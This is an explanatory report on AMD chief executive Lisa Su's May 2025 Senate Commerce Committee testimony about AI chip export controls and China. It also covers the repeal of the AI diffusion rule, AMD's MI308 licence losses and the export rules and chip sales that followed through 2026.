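# Lisa Su's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on the AI race, May 2025

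## What was the hearing, and what did AMD have at stake?

On 8 May 2025 Lisa Su, chair and chief executive of the American chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), testified before the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation at a hearing on how the United States could stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence. Su was one of four witnesses, and 22 of the committee's 28 senators attended. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), contains her spoken testimony, her prepared statement, and her later written answers to six senators.

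The witnesses represented different parts of what the industry calls the "AI stack", the layers of technology behind AI products, from chips and data centres through models to applications. Su runs AMD, which designs chips. Michael Intrator's company, CoreWeave, rents out computing power from more than 30 data centres in 15 states. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which trains models and sells ChatGPT. He told the senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. Brad Smith is president of Microsoft, which owns data centres, sells cloud computing and builds AI into its own software. All four witnesses came from companies that build or sell AI, and nobody on the panel represented the agencies that write export rules or the industry's critics.

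The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gave the hearing's purpose as examining how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up American AI. In his opening remarks, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, held up the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s as the model and the European Union as the warning. He promised a bill for a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out products under relaxed rules. He also called Joe Biden's last export rule on AI chips harmful because he thought it would have handed key markets to China.

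Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed with Cruz about that rule, and the two had jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt it. She wanted chips exported widely, but on the condition that foreign buyers follow American rules, keep China from getting the chips, let the United States verify their compliance, and open their markets to American cloud companies. Unlike Cruz, who mostly wanted less from government, she also wanted technical standards, money for the National Science Foundation, and further work under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production and research. "Export controls are not a trade strategy," she told the hearing. A press release from the committee's Democrats, *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, presented the line as a criticism of Donald Trump's trade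 policy.

### Chips and licences

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models. It carries out thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. This suits AI models because most of their work is multiplying very large grids of numbers. AMD sells its accelerators under the brand name Instinct. It also sells processors for servers, personal computers and game consoles. AMD's *Form 10-K*, its annual report, for 2024 names Nvidia and Intel as its main rivals in data centres.

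AMD is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces the silicon wafers for its high-performance chips, and partners in the Asia-Pacific region package and test the finished products. An AMD accelerator may therefore reach a foreign buyer without ever entering the United States. The US government can still control its sale, because American export law covers certain goods produced abroad as well as those of US origin.

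Export controls forbid companies to send certain goods to certain countries or users, or require a government licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the relevant ones. A licence requirement allows sales in principle, but in practice much depends on whether officials presume approval or denial, and on how long they take. In its quarterly report that spring, AMD warned investors that it might not get licences or timely answers, and that a licence might carry conditions it could not meet.

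### The AI diffusion rule

Cruz and Cantwell both opposed the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Earlier controls on AI chips had mainly targeted China, but the new rule extended licensing to most of the world. The administration mainly wanted to stop Chinese firms from obtaining through third countries the chips they could not import directly. It also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries.

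It sorted countries into three tiers. In the first stood [eighteen allies](#) with almost unrestricted access to American chips.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the first-tier countries. The third tier held China and other countries under a US arms embargo, which remained under the existing presumption of denial. The rule's main novelty was the middle tier, which held all other countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as middle-tier countries whose AI plans depended on getting more computing power.

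The rule set a cap for each country in the middle tier. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials would presume approval of licences until a country's total reached its allocation, and then deny them. The law-firm digest LexBlog gives the allocation as 790 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of a chip's computing power) for 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator of the time, counts for a little under 16,000 TPP, so the cap was roughly 50,000 H100s per country. A government that committed to protecting the chips in line with US security interests could receive up to double its allocation.

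Several routes led around the cap:

- Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national total. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) put the threshold at roughly 1,700 advanced accelerators.
- American and allied companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in any country not under an arms embargo. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. Companies with American headquarters also had to keep at least half at home.
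- Companies based elsewhere, outside the embargoed countries, could seek permission to build up to a set scale in specified places, separately from the host country's cap.
- Shipments for developing, producing and storing the chips were exempt unless they went to an embargoed country, a provision that matters to a fabless company whose products cross borders during manufacture.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy of it. Exporters would need authorisation to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, again with exceptions for allies. The control did not apply to models whose weights were already openly available, or to closed models weaker than the best open ones.

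The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) did not require companies to comply with most of this until 15 May 2025, and in the end they never had to. On 7 May, the day before the hearing, a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the Trump administration planned to rescind the rule. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that the step was expected on the day of the testimony, but the formal announcement came on 13 May, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Cruz welcomed the plan in his opening remarks. By the time Su spoke, the open question was what would replace the rule.

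### What the April licence requirement cost AMD

A separate export control was already costing AMD money, and rescinding the diffusion rule would not lift it. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence to export the MI308, the Instinct accelerator that AMD sold to China. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the requirement applied to China including Hong Kong and Macau, the other arms-embargoed countries, and any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. AMD said it would apply for licences but could not be sure of getting any, and it expected charges of up to about $800 million.

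That $800 million charge covered inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves for chips that AMD had made or ordered and might now be unable to sell. Separately, AMD told analysts on 6 May, two days before the hearing, to expect lost sales to reduce its 2025 revenue by $1.5 billion, about $700 million of it in the second quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The two amounts don't add up to AMD's lost profit, because the $1.5 billion is what customers would have paid for the chips and the $800 million reflects what AMD had spent or committed on them.

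The $1.5 billion in revenue that AMD expected to lose to the US controls was just under 5 per cent of the $31.03 billion Wall Street had forecast for the year (RTÉ, *AMD forecasts $1.5 billion revenue hit from US curbs*). The share was larger in the second quarter, for which AMD (2025) forecast revenue of about $7.4 billion. The $700 million it expected to lose that quarter was close to 9 per cent of what it would otherwise have expected. Su called the controls "a headwind" but a well-contained one, and still expected AI chip revenue to grow by "strong double digits" in 2025.

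The loss was larger relative to AMD's accelerator business than to the company as a whole. The Next Platform's *China Export Controls Whack AMD Datacenter GPU Business* estimated the loss at 22 per cent of the publication's projected Instinct sales for 2025, compared with about 6 per cent of equivalent sales at Nvidia, which faced its own $5.5 billion charge. These figures are rough because The Next Platform had to model Instinct revenue from partial disclosures. The article also uses two baselines for the year, $6.83 billion and $7.61 billion, and the loss is nearer 20 per cent of the higher one. AMD was smaller than Nvidia and had fewer large customers to replace the lost sales.

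Some press reports misdescribed the cause. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, attributed the $800 million charge to "new US tariffs on chip exports to China", although the same article also correctly mentions a licence. AMD needed permission to ship the MI308, but it faced no tariff, which is a tax normally placed on imports. For the second quarter, AMD (2025) reported about $800 million in inventory and related charges, as forecast, and an operating loss of $134 million on record revenue of $7.7 billion.

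AMD's business in China extended well beyond one accelerator. Its annual report puts 2024 sales to China, including Hong Kong, at $6.23 billion out of $25.79 billion, or 24 per cent, up from 15 per cent the year before. Only the United States was a bigger market. The China figure covers all AMD products and is based on customers' billing addresses, so it does not show where the chips ended up or how many were AI accelerators. The expected MI308 loss equals about a quarter of that year's China sales. AMD therefore had a good deal of other Chinese business that the April requirement did not affect but that broader controls or Chinese retaliation could.

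AMD also had a market in the countries in the diffusion rule's middle tier. It billed $3.6 billion to customers in Singapore in 2024, though here too the billing address may not be where the products ended up. In its May results, AMD mentioned a large deployment of Instinct accelerators in France by Core42, part of the Emirati group G42. Su therefore had a commercial reason to want wide access to foreign markets, whatever happened to the MI308.

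### What Su put before the senators

Su organised her testimony around five priorities. The United States should "run faster", which meant better chips as well as data centres and the power to run them. It should champion open ecosystems, her term for hardware and software from different vendors that work together through shared standards. It should build up domestic manufacturing and advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and memory into one chip. It should invest in talent through education, training and immigration. Finally, it should balance national security with the adoption of American technology abroad, because countries that cannot get American products will turn to others.

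This list reflects AMD's interests, most clearly on open ecosystems. AMD's quarterly report names Nvidia's "proprietary software ecosystem" as one of the things that steer customers away from AMD, and shared standards would make switching easier. One would expect the second-largest seller to argue for openness, though that does not make the argument wrong.

Two of the other three companies testifying were also AMD's partners. Su spoke of "deep partnerships with Microsoft and OpenAI", and her prepared statement said the work spanned hardware, software and systems. She gave no dollar amounts or contract terms. AMD had long worked with Microsoft. It designs the processors in Microsoft's Xbox consoles, and its quarterly report lists the loss of Microsoft's support as a risk to the whole business. The federal government was also a partner. Su pointed out that AMD chips powered Frontier and El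 Capitan, then the world's two fastest supercomputers, both at Department of Energy laboratories.

Su's written and spoken versions of the fifth priority differ slightly. In *Testimony for the Record*, Su (2025) named the rule then being withdrawn, writing that as the government "considers policies like AI diffusion", it should remember that the United States wants the world building on its platforms. At the hearing she referred only to "the area of export controls". The previous day's news may explain the change, or she may just have been speaking loosely from notes. She did not mention China, the MI308 or the $800 million in either version.

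## What did Su argue about export controls and China?

Su gave her view of export controls in a few sentences of her opening remarks. She explained her reasons piecemeal over the next three hours, in replies to several senators.

### The adoption argument

Su said the United States leads in AI because it has the best technology, but that it is in a race and could lose that lead. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked whether companies were weighing America against China as a place to do AI business. Su answered that there is "a hunger for AI" abroad, and that countries which find American technology hard to get "will choose what is available". If that meant Chinese technology, she said, it would be an outcome "that we would not like to see".

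In Su's account, losing a sale matters because customers' use of a rival's products helps the rival improve them. She said in her opening remarks that competing products may be worse now, but "usage really spurs innovation". In her prepared statement, Su (2025) wrote that the alternatives "will mature over time".

She told Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, that the same process works in America's favour. Leadership brings users, and users bring "more developers that make our technology better", which widens the lead. She called this a "vicious positive cycle", presumably meaning a virtuous one. As in other computing markets, programmers tune their code to the chips they have, later buyers find more working software for those chips, and each new buyer gives programmers another reason to keep writing for them. The same effect protects Nvidia from AMD. Tom's Hardware's *After projecting losses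 of USD1.5 billion* attributes Nvidia's dominance partly to CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips.

In his prepared statement, Brad Smith of Microsoft recalled that American and European firms once set the standards for telephone networks. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, then invested heavily, sold with state subsidies across the developing world, and became the backbone of many countries' systems before Washington began to worry about security. This precedent only partly supports Su's argument. Phone network equipment ties a country to its supplier because it stays in place for many years, but data centres replace their accelerators much sooner, so any lasting tie in AI would have to come mostly from software and habit.

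People outside the chip business make the argument too. In March 2026, *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* (Kennedy, 2026) argued that technical leadership was "necessary but insufficient" and that power would go to the most widely adopted AI ecosystem. Kennedy added that many emerging markets are also unprepared to use AI models. If so, easier access to American chips would not win those markets by itself.

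### What she conceded

Su accepted export controls in principle each time the subject came up. "Some restrictions are necessary," she told Ted Cruz near the end of the hearing, adding that the issue was as much about national security as about AI diffusion. She told Maria Cantwell that allies should get American technology "with the appropriate controls in place" and that the country could both supply them and maintain those controls.

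Su used the word allies "in the very broadest sense". That was much wider than the "tech NATO" Cantwell had just proposed, in which the five most sophisticated technological democracies would set the rules. Su did not say which countries she would exclude. The word would not ordinarily include China, but dozens of countries are less close to the United States than Britain is and closer than China is, and those were the countries subject to the diffusion rule's caps.

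Su did not ask the senators to allow sales to China, and she did not mention the MI308. Cruz said that Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, "even in China", while others wanted to hold back at least the most advanced processors, and he invited the witnesses' views. Su responded by talking about allies. A day earlier, she had described China as a "large opportunity" for the chip and AI industry, according to NBC News Clone's *AMD CEO Lisa Su calls China a 'large opportunity'*, a copy of an NBC News report. She seems to have chosen not to argue for Chinese sales before the committee, and her silence there is weak evidence that she had given up on the Chinese market.

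Su asked for a rule that would be simple, stable, and easy to follow and enforce. These are reasonable things for a company to want when it plans products years ahead, but they don't settle how strict the rule should be, since a flat ban and free trade are both simple. Su said that "the devil is in the details", but she offered no performance threshold, list of countries or test for deciding who should get what.

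Su's criteria count against the one-off deals then under discussion in Washington, which would use chip exports as leverage in wider negotiations and would be neither simple nor predictable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed a series of such deals among the Trump administration's possible options, along with repeal with no replacement. Carnegie preferred to keep some form of country tiers, with changes, and nothing Su asked for rules that out.

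### How far behind she thought China was

When Cruz asked who was winning, Su spoke only about chips. She said America was ahead and had the best AI accelerators in the world. China was "certainly catching up" despite restrictions on the technology it could use, she said, because "there are multiple ways to do things" and a country without the best chips "can get a lot done". She did not estimate the size of the gap. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, later did so in a question to Sam Altman, putting it at perhaps two to six months in language models and more like a couple of years in chips.

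Cruz also asked how big a deal DeepSeek was. The Chinese company had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a strong AI model that anyone could download. Su placed it "somewhere in between" a seismic shock and a minor event. She concluded that people working under constraints find other methods, and that the model's open release was probably the main reason for its impact.

The other witnesses differed mainly in emphasis. Altman said DeepSeek was "not a huge deal", though he would worry if its app seemed likely to overtake ChatGPT. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave thought DeepSeek had made the wider public aware of a competitor that already existed. Smith agreed with Su and said almost all of DeepSeek's roughly 200 employees had left university within the previous four years, because the company wanted people without traditional ways of working.

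### Her written answers on screening and threats

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked after the hearing what AMD was doing to keep its products out of the wrong hands. Su replied that every order must pass an export compliance review. Software blocks sales to sanctioned parties and to prohibited places and uses. AMD screens each party before doing business with it, using some of the same outside databases as the US government, and investigates any warning signs further. It also collects point-of-sale records to learn about customers who buy through a distributor. Specialists in six countries run the system, and all employees take annual compliance training.

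This is AMD's own description of its programme, and it includes no figures for orders the company refused or chips that were diverted. Schatz had also asked about research into hardware security, but Su did not name any chip feature that would prevent or reveal diversion.

Screening works best against buyers with a history, and a newly registered company can pass a database check because it has none. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a policy statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries and that documented smuggling cases involved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Su acknowledged that enforcement needs "rigorous oversight across the supply chain" and wanted the government to have enough resources to monitor compliance. Anthropic disagreed with her about the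 diffusion rule but also asked for more enforcement funding.

Schatz then asked what Su considered the greatest national security threat from China's use of AI. She wrote that AMD "is not in a position to identify or prioritize national security threats". She pointed to the export regulations for recommendations, saying they already described the threats and restricted exports accordingly.

Intrator and Smith did answer the same question. Intrator named China's policy of joining civilian and military technology and its effort to make Chinese AI the foundation of other countries' systems. He also wrote that carefully calibrated controls would limit China's access to vital AI technology. Smith listed surveillance, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Su asked Congress to balance security against adoption but gave an estimate only for adoption, though a chip executive may have good reasons to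 leave judgements about security to intelligence agencies.

### Four answers on replacing the diffusion rule

Cruz put the replacement question to all four witnesses. None of them wanted to do without restrictions altogether.

Smith's answer was the most specific. He would abolish the caps on middle-tier countries and let even the most advanced accelerators go to foreign data centres if a trusted operator ran them, met physical and cybersecurity standards, and guarded against diversion. He also wanted safeguards to keep the Chinese military from using those machines in any country, and a ban on uses such as designing biological or nuclear weapons. Much of this was already in the Biden rule. In a written answer to Cantwell, Smith said the rule's security standards "point in a sensible direction", but he objected to its country tiers and quantity limits. Microsoft would expect to count as a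 trusted operator, so his plan would remove the limits that hurt it and keep requirements that a large cloud company can meet more easily than a small one.

Altman wanted the guiding idea to be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". He said OpenAI would build its largest data centres, train its models and do its core research in the United States, and work with partners to build centres abroad that would run the finished models for users. He presented this mostly as the company's intention, but also said the creation of the most important models "should still happen here". The Biden administration had sought something similar through its rule.

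Intrator said that national security came first and that the rule had given industry too little chance to take part, but he proposed no terms. Su went slightly further, asking for simple rules that would let allies use American technology while protecting it.

Su's answer is less compatible with Smith's than it sounds. Officials can enforce a cap by counting chips, but to enforce Smith's conditions they would have to keep track of who is using a data centre in another country and for what. That might protect security better, but it would not be simple. Most of the work would fall on data centre operators rather than AMD, whose part in a sale is largely over once the chips arrive.

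### The case for tight controls

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department nine days before the hearing, was the fullest defence of the diffusion rule that spring. In it, the AI developer urged the government to keep and strengthen the rule. Anthropic had its own interests, since it buys computing power rather than selling chips and competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls restrain.

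Anthropic's argument began with scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. Whoever has more good chips can therefore build better models. Export controls limit how advanced a chip a restricted country may buy, while American chips keep improving, so the gap should widen each year. Anthropic estimated that by 2027 countries confined to older, permitted chips could face training costs ten times as high.

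It also compared efficiency, reporting that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about half as many calculations per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Since the chips of 2019 and 2020, Huawei had improved by 14 per cent on this measure and Nvidia by 167 per cent. Software was a further difficulty, and DeepSeek had reportedly judged that a viable Chinese combination of hardware and software was years away.

Anthropic's evidence that controls had already slowed China is weaker. It cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased their training computation about fivefold each year and Chinese laboratories about threefold. But the United States first restricted sales of leading AI accelerators to China as a whole in the autumn of 2022. The slowdown had begun almost a year earlier, so something other than the controls must explain at least part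 of it.

Defenders of the rule also disputed Su's assumption that restricting exports hinders the adoption of American technology. Heim (2025), in the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, asked whether export controls could themselves create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* explains how they might: firms in middle-tier countries would get chips by aligning with American technology and disentangling themselves from China's, so scarcity would give Washington bargaining power.

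Both sides agree that America has the best chips. Buyers will accept many conditions if its lead is large, because they have no alternative, but they will turn to Huawei if the lead is small. Su's warning therefore depends on Chinese suppliers being close enough to serve as substitutes, and she told Cruz only that they were catching up.

The think tank CNAS took a position between the two. In comments dated 29 April, CNAS (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims and warned that even a short pause could "open the floodgates" to stockpiling and smuggling. It also conceded that the rule's complexity had caused substantial concern among foreign partners, and urged officials to write only what they could enforce. This is close to the form of rule Su wanted, although CNAS thought this rule might preserve the American lead.

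The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the tiers implied a world in which a small group of countries dominated the rest, and that the attempt might have the opposite of its intended effect. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in the Times of Ahmedabad (2025), replied to Anthropic that China had half the world's AI researchers and that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". The point about talent is serious, but Anthropic had not denied it. It had claimed that talented people achieve less with fewer chips.

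### Does the argument extend to China itself?

Su's reasoning also applies to China. A Chinese company that cannot buy an American accelerator will also choose what is available, and its money and programmers will then help improve Huawei's products. If anything, the effect should be stronger in China, because Huawei is a domestic supplier. According to Cruz's description of its position, Nvidia accepted this conclusion.

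The benefit of refusing sales is different for China, however. Limiting sales to a friendly country mainly closes a possible smuggling route, while limiting sales to China keeps computing power from the laboratories, and perhaps the armed forces, that Washington is trying to outpace. Su's argument about lost adoption cannot establish that the loss outweighs this benefit. That comparison requires the threat assessment she declined to give Schatz. A senator could therefore accept everything she said about allies and still vote to block the MI308.

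Selling chips to China could help American hardware companies while hurting American software companies. A Chinese laboratory might train its models on AMD chips, and those models might then win customers from ChatGPT. Altman wanted the world to adopt the entire American AI stack, but AMD earns its money near the bottom of that stack and would be paid for its chips even if ChatGPT lost those customers.

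Selling American chips to China might not stop it from developing its own. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle and a fierce opponent of the diffusion rule, thought it naive to expect China not to "pour all resources necessary" into taking the lead (*America Last?*, 2025). If he was right, Beijing would fund domestic chips whether or not American ones were on sale, though sales might still slow the effort by taking customers from Huawei.

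### If constraints spur invention

Su and Smith both said that DeepSeek's engineers had found new methods because they were short of resources. That is awkward for someone who wants looser controls, because a restriction can force people to find a way around it only if it limits what they can do.

Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the embargo on high-end chips a major problem. He said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power of American ones for the same results, or up to four times when less efficient use of data was included. Those multiples describe how much computing power a company needs, not how much the embargo lets it get, though a company that needs more will suffer more from a shortage. DeepSeek had also bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 accelerators before controls covered them, so R1 is poor evidence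 of what a company can do without American chips.

Chhabra (2025) testified in December 2025 that Xi Jinping had told a Politburo study session in April of that year that China was short of "basic theory and key core technologies" in AI and had to "face up to the gap". The remark fits the view that chip controls are constraining China, although Xi was speaking about more than chips.

The policy question is whether the inventions leave China better off than the missing chips would have. Clever training methods probably don't. DeepSeek could have used the same methods with more chips, and because it released its model openly, American companies with far more computing power could learn from it too. Su said that "we learned a few things".

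The concern that controls will strengthen China's domestic chip industry is harder to dismiss. Controls give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have won, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which credits the diffusion rule with real advantages, also describes China's push for self-sufficiency as a response to American controls. Su's point about alternatives that "mature over time" is strongest here, but how much it matters depends on how long the AI race lasts. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. On that schedule, delaying China by a few years could justify almost any commercial loss. A mature Chinese competitor would matter much more if the race lasted fifteen years. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), an economic model published by RAND, is consistent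 with both views. It concludes that export controls can delay the spread of a technology but may not contain it permanently.

### Can a rival with few chips fill the gap?

Countries that are denied American chips can "choose what is available" only if another supplier has chips to sell. Anthropic cited an estimate that only a fifth of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects. Smith, while warning the senators about Chinese competition, described the chips that China had begun offering to developing countries as "scarce". A supplier that struggles to meet demand at home cannot quickly supply every buyer the United States turns away. Some of those buyers would wait or make do with fewer American chips.

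Countries under the diffusion rule's caps would still have had some American chips, since only unusually large projects would have reached the limits. Smith replied that confidence mattered more than the number. He said that by imposing the caps, the United States had told 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American supply, and a government planning critical infrastructure might look elsewhere long before it ran short. This is a better argument than Su's because it holds even if China has few chips to sell today, as long as a government doubts America's word and believes China's.

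Small volumes of Chinese chips can also have a large effect if Beijing chooses where to send them. A few thousand subsidised accelerators would mean little in the United States but could fill a poorer country's first national data centre, and its engineers would then learn on Chinese software. Some Chinese technology can spread without Chinese chips. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, worried at the hearing that developers in poorer countries would build on free models such as DeepSeek's. Those models can run on American accelerators, including AMD's, so selling more hardware abroad would do little to stop their spread.

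## Did later export rules and chip sales bear her argument out?

On 13 May 2025, five days after the hearing, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. It told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, without saying when it would come or what it would contain. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that, for practical purposes, the controls were back to where they were before January. Exporters no longer faced national caps on sales to India, Malaysia or Singapore, but they still needed licences for China and a longer list of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

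The department issued three guidance documents the same day. One complicates any test of Su's argument because it made Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the main alternative to American chips, legally risky to choose. The department presumed that Huawei had developed or produced them in breach of American export law, so anyone who bought, sold, financed or used one could be committing a further breach.

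The second document covered training AI models for Chinese companies. A seller could need a licence to supply chips for that purpose, even to a cloud provider in another country, if it knew the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The third document listed warning signs that a buyer might divert chips. It advised sellers to check when a customer was incorporated, who owned it, and whether the data centre named in the order could run the equipment. Those checks could catch the new shell companies that database screening misses.

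### Was there a simple, stable replacement?

Eight months later, the department had not issued a general replacement for the diffusion rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, written after a new rule on China in January 2026, notes that the department had not formally rescinded the diffusion rule either. Exporters were still relying on an instruction to officials, which the department could withdraw.

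The January rule went further than anything Su had asked the senators for. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both much stronger than the chips the companies had designed for China, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), carried this out. For these chips and weaker ones, officials would stop presuming that export applications should be denied and judge each on its merits.

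The conditions are demanding. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), an applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that officials still presume denial for shipments from outside the United States. AMD's accelerators come from factories in Asia, so any bound for China would have to be shipped to the United States first.

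The detour through the United States also lets the government collect money. A separate proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the country, with exemptions for those that support the US technology supply chain. Baker McKenzie treats the tariff and the licensing rule as parts of a single policy. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports. An AMD accelerator headed for China could now be subject to a tariff as well as a licence requirement.

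On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they were located, needed licences for advanced accelerators. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an enforcement gap might have let such companies buy Nvidia's best chips without licences for 18 months, and that Trump officials disputed whether the gap had existed. A year earlier, Baker McKenzie had listed the same requirement as still in force. Specialist lawyers and the press read the law so differently that it was hardly "easy to follow".

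A week after the January rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee moved in the opposite direction, voting 42 to 2 for a bill from its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would write a licence requirement for certain chips into law. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) described the White House as a prominent opponent of the policy.

Su therefore got much of the access she wanted, but not the kind of rule she wanted. The rules for sales to India or Malaysia were simple because the government had stopped enforcing the caps. But the terms for sales to China had changed three times in nine months and could change again with the next deal or vote.

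### The Gulf agreements

AMD announced its largest Gulf agreement on the day the government announced the rescission. The customer was Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the two companies spoke of investing up to $10 billion. In its results for the second quarter of 2025, AMD described the plan as 500 megawatts of AI computing capacity over five years, measured by the electricity the machines draw. By February 2026 the planned capacity had doubled, and AMD (2026) listed plans for a joint venture with Humain and the network equipment maker Cisco that would deliver one gigawatt by 2030.

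These are announcements, and neither set of results shows how many chips were delivered to Humain or any revenue from Humain. The $10 billion is a ceiling on joint investment, so it does not measure AMD's sales.

Even without the diffusion rule, Saudi and Emirati buyers needed American permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati group G42 to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. That figure, too, was a limit on purchases rather than a count of chips delivered. The approvals covered only two named companies, which made them closer to one-off deals than to a general rule, but AMD still had good reason to welcome the business.

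AMD has made similar announcements elsewhere. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) said it was developing AI systems with Tata Consultancy Services for India, which was in the diffusion rule's middle tier, and working with Naver Cloud in South Korea, a first-tier ally. It gave no volumes for either. In the same release, AMD said Meta planned to deploy up to six gigawatts of its accelerators, six times the Saudi target.

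AMD's growth is poor evidence about foreign access. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that the company's data centre revenue rose 97 per cent in a year to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Su told analysts that sales of server processors to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled. The diffusion rule's caps did not target these ordinary processors, and many of the largest buyers are American.

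### What happened to the MI308?

In August 2025, AMD still had no permission to sell the MI308 in China. It told investors that its licence applications were under review and left those sales out of its forecast. That month, the press reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for licences, and Trump confirmed the arrangement. Licensing decisions are supposed to depend on whether a sale endangers national security, which sharing the revenue does not change.

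In November AMD (2025) again reported no MI308 revenue from China for the quarter, although Su said the company had received some licences. Sales resumed in the last quarter of the year.

| Quarter | AMD's total revenue | MI308 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $7.7 billion | No sales figure; about $800 million in charges |
| Q3 2025 | $9.2 billion | None |
| Q4 2025 | $10.3 billion | About $390 million |
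| Q1 2026 | $10.3 billion | About $100 million forecast; no separate result in the earnings release |
| Q2 2026 | About $11.5 billion | No amount in AMD's forecast |
| Q3 2026 | $13.4 billion | No amount in AMD's forecast |

The second-quarter total for 2026 is calculated from the growth rate in the next quarter's forecast by AMD (2026). *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) gives the third-quarter total. A forecast that gives no amount for the MI308 does not prove that AMD sold none.

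The $390 million was about a quarter of the $1.5 billion in revenue that AMD had expected to lose in 2025. According to MarketBeat, Su said the sales filled orders from early 2025, before the licence requirement. So they show that some customers still wanted chips they had ordered months earlier, but not that Chinese companies were placing new orders.

AMD's accounts suggest that it earned little from these sales. It released $360 million of the money it had set aside for unsellable MI308 stock, which cut the net charge for the year to about $440 million. To show investors its underlying performance, AMD excluded $430 million of gross profit linked to the reserve release and the Chinese sales together. Subtracting the $360 million leaves about $70 million of gross profit on $390 million of sales, or 18 per cent, against about 55 per cent on everything else AMD sold. The earnings release does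 not explain the difference, but a 15 per cent payment to the government could account for part of it.

Despite the export controls, AMD's 2025 revenue was $34.6 billion, well above the $31.03 billion Wall Street had forecast in May, so Su's description of them as a contained "headwind" was accurate. AMD's revenue doesn't show whether the controls harmed American leadership, since a company can prosper while its country loses a market that will matter later. But it does weaken any suggestion that AMD needed Chinese accelerator sales to pay for its next generation of chips.

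### What Su has said since about selling to China

Su has been much more open about Chinese sales with investors than she was with the senators. In November 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce, she called the MI308 situation fluid, thanked the administration for its support, and said AMD was still assessing customer demand. AMD had a stock of partly finished chips ready if the market opened. A month later, Reuters reported her saying that AMD was prepared to pay the 15 per cent.

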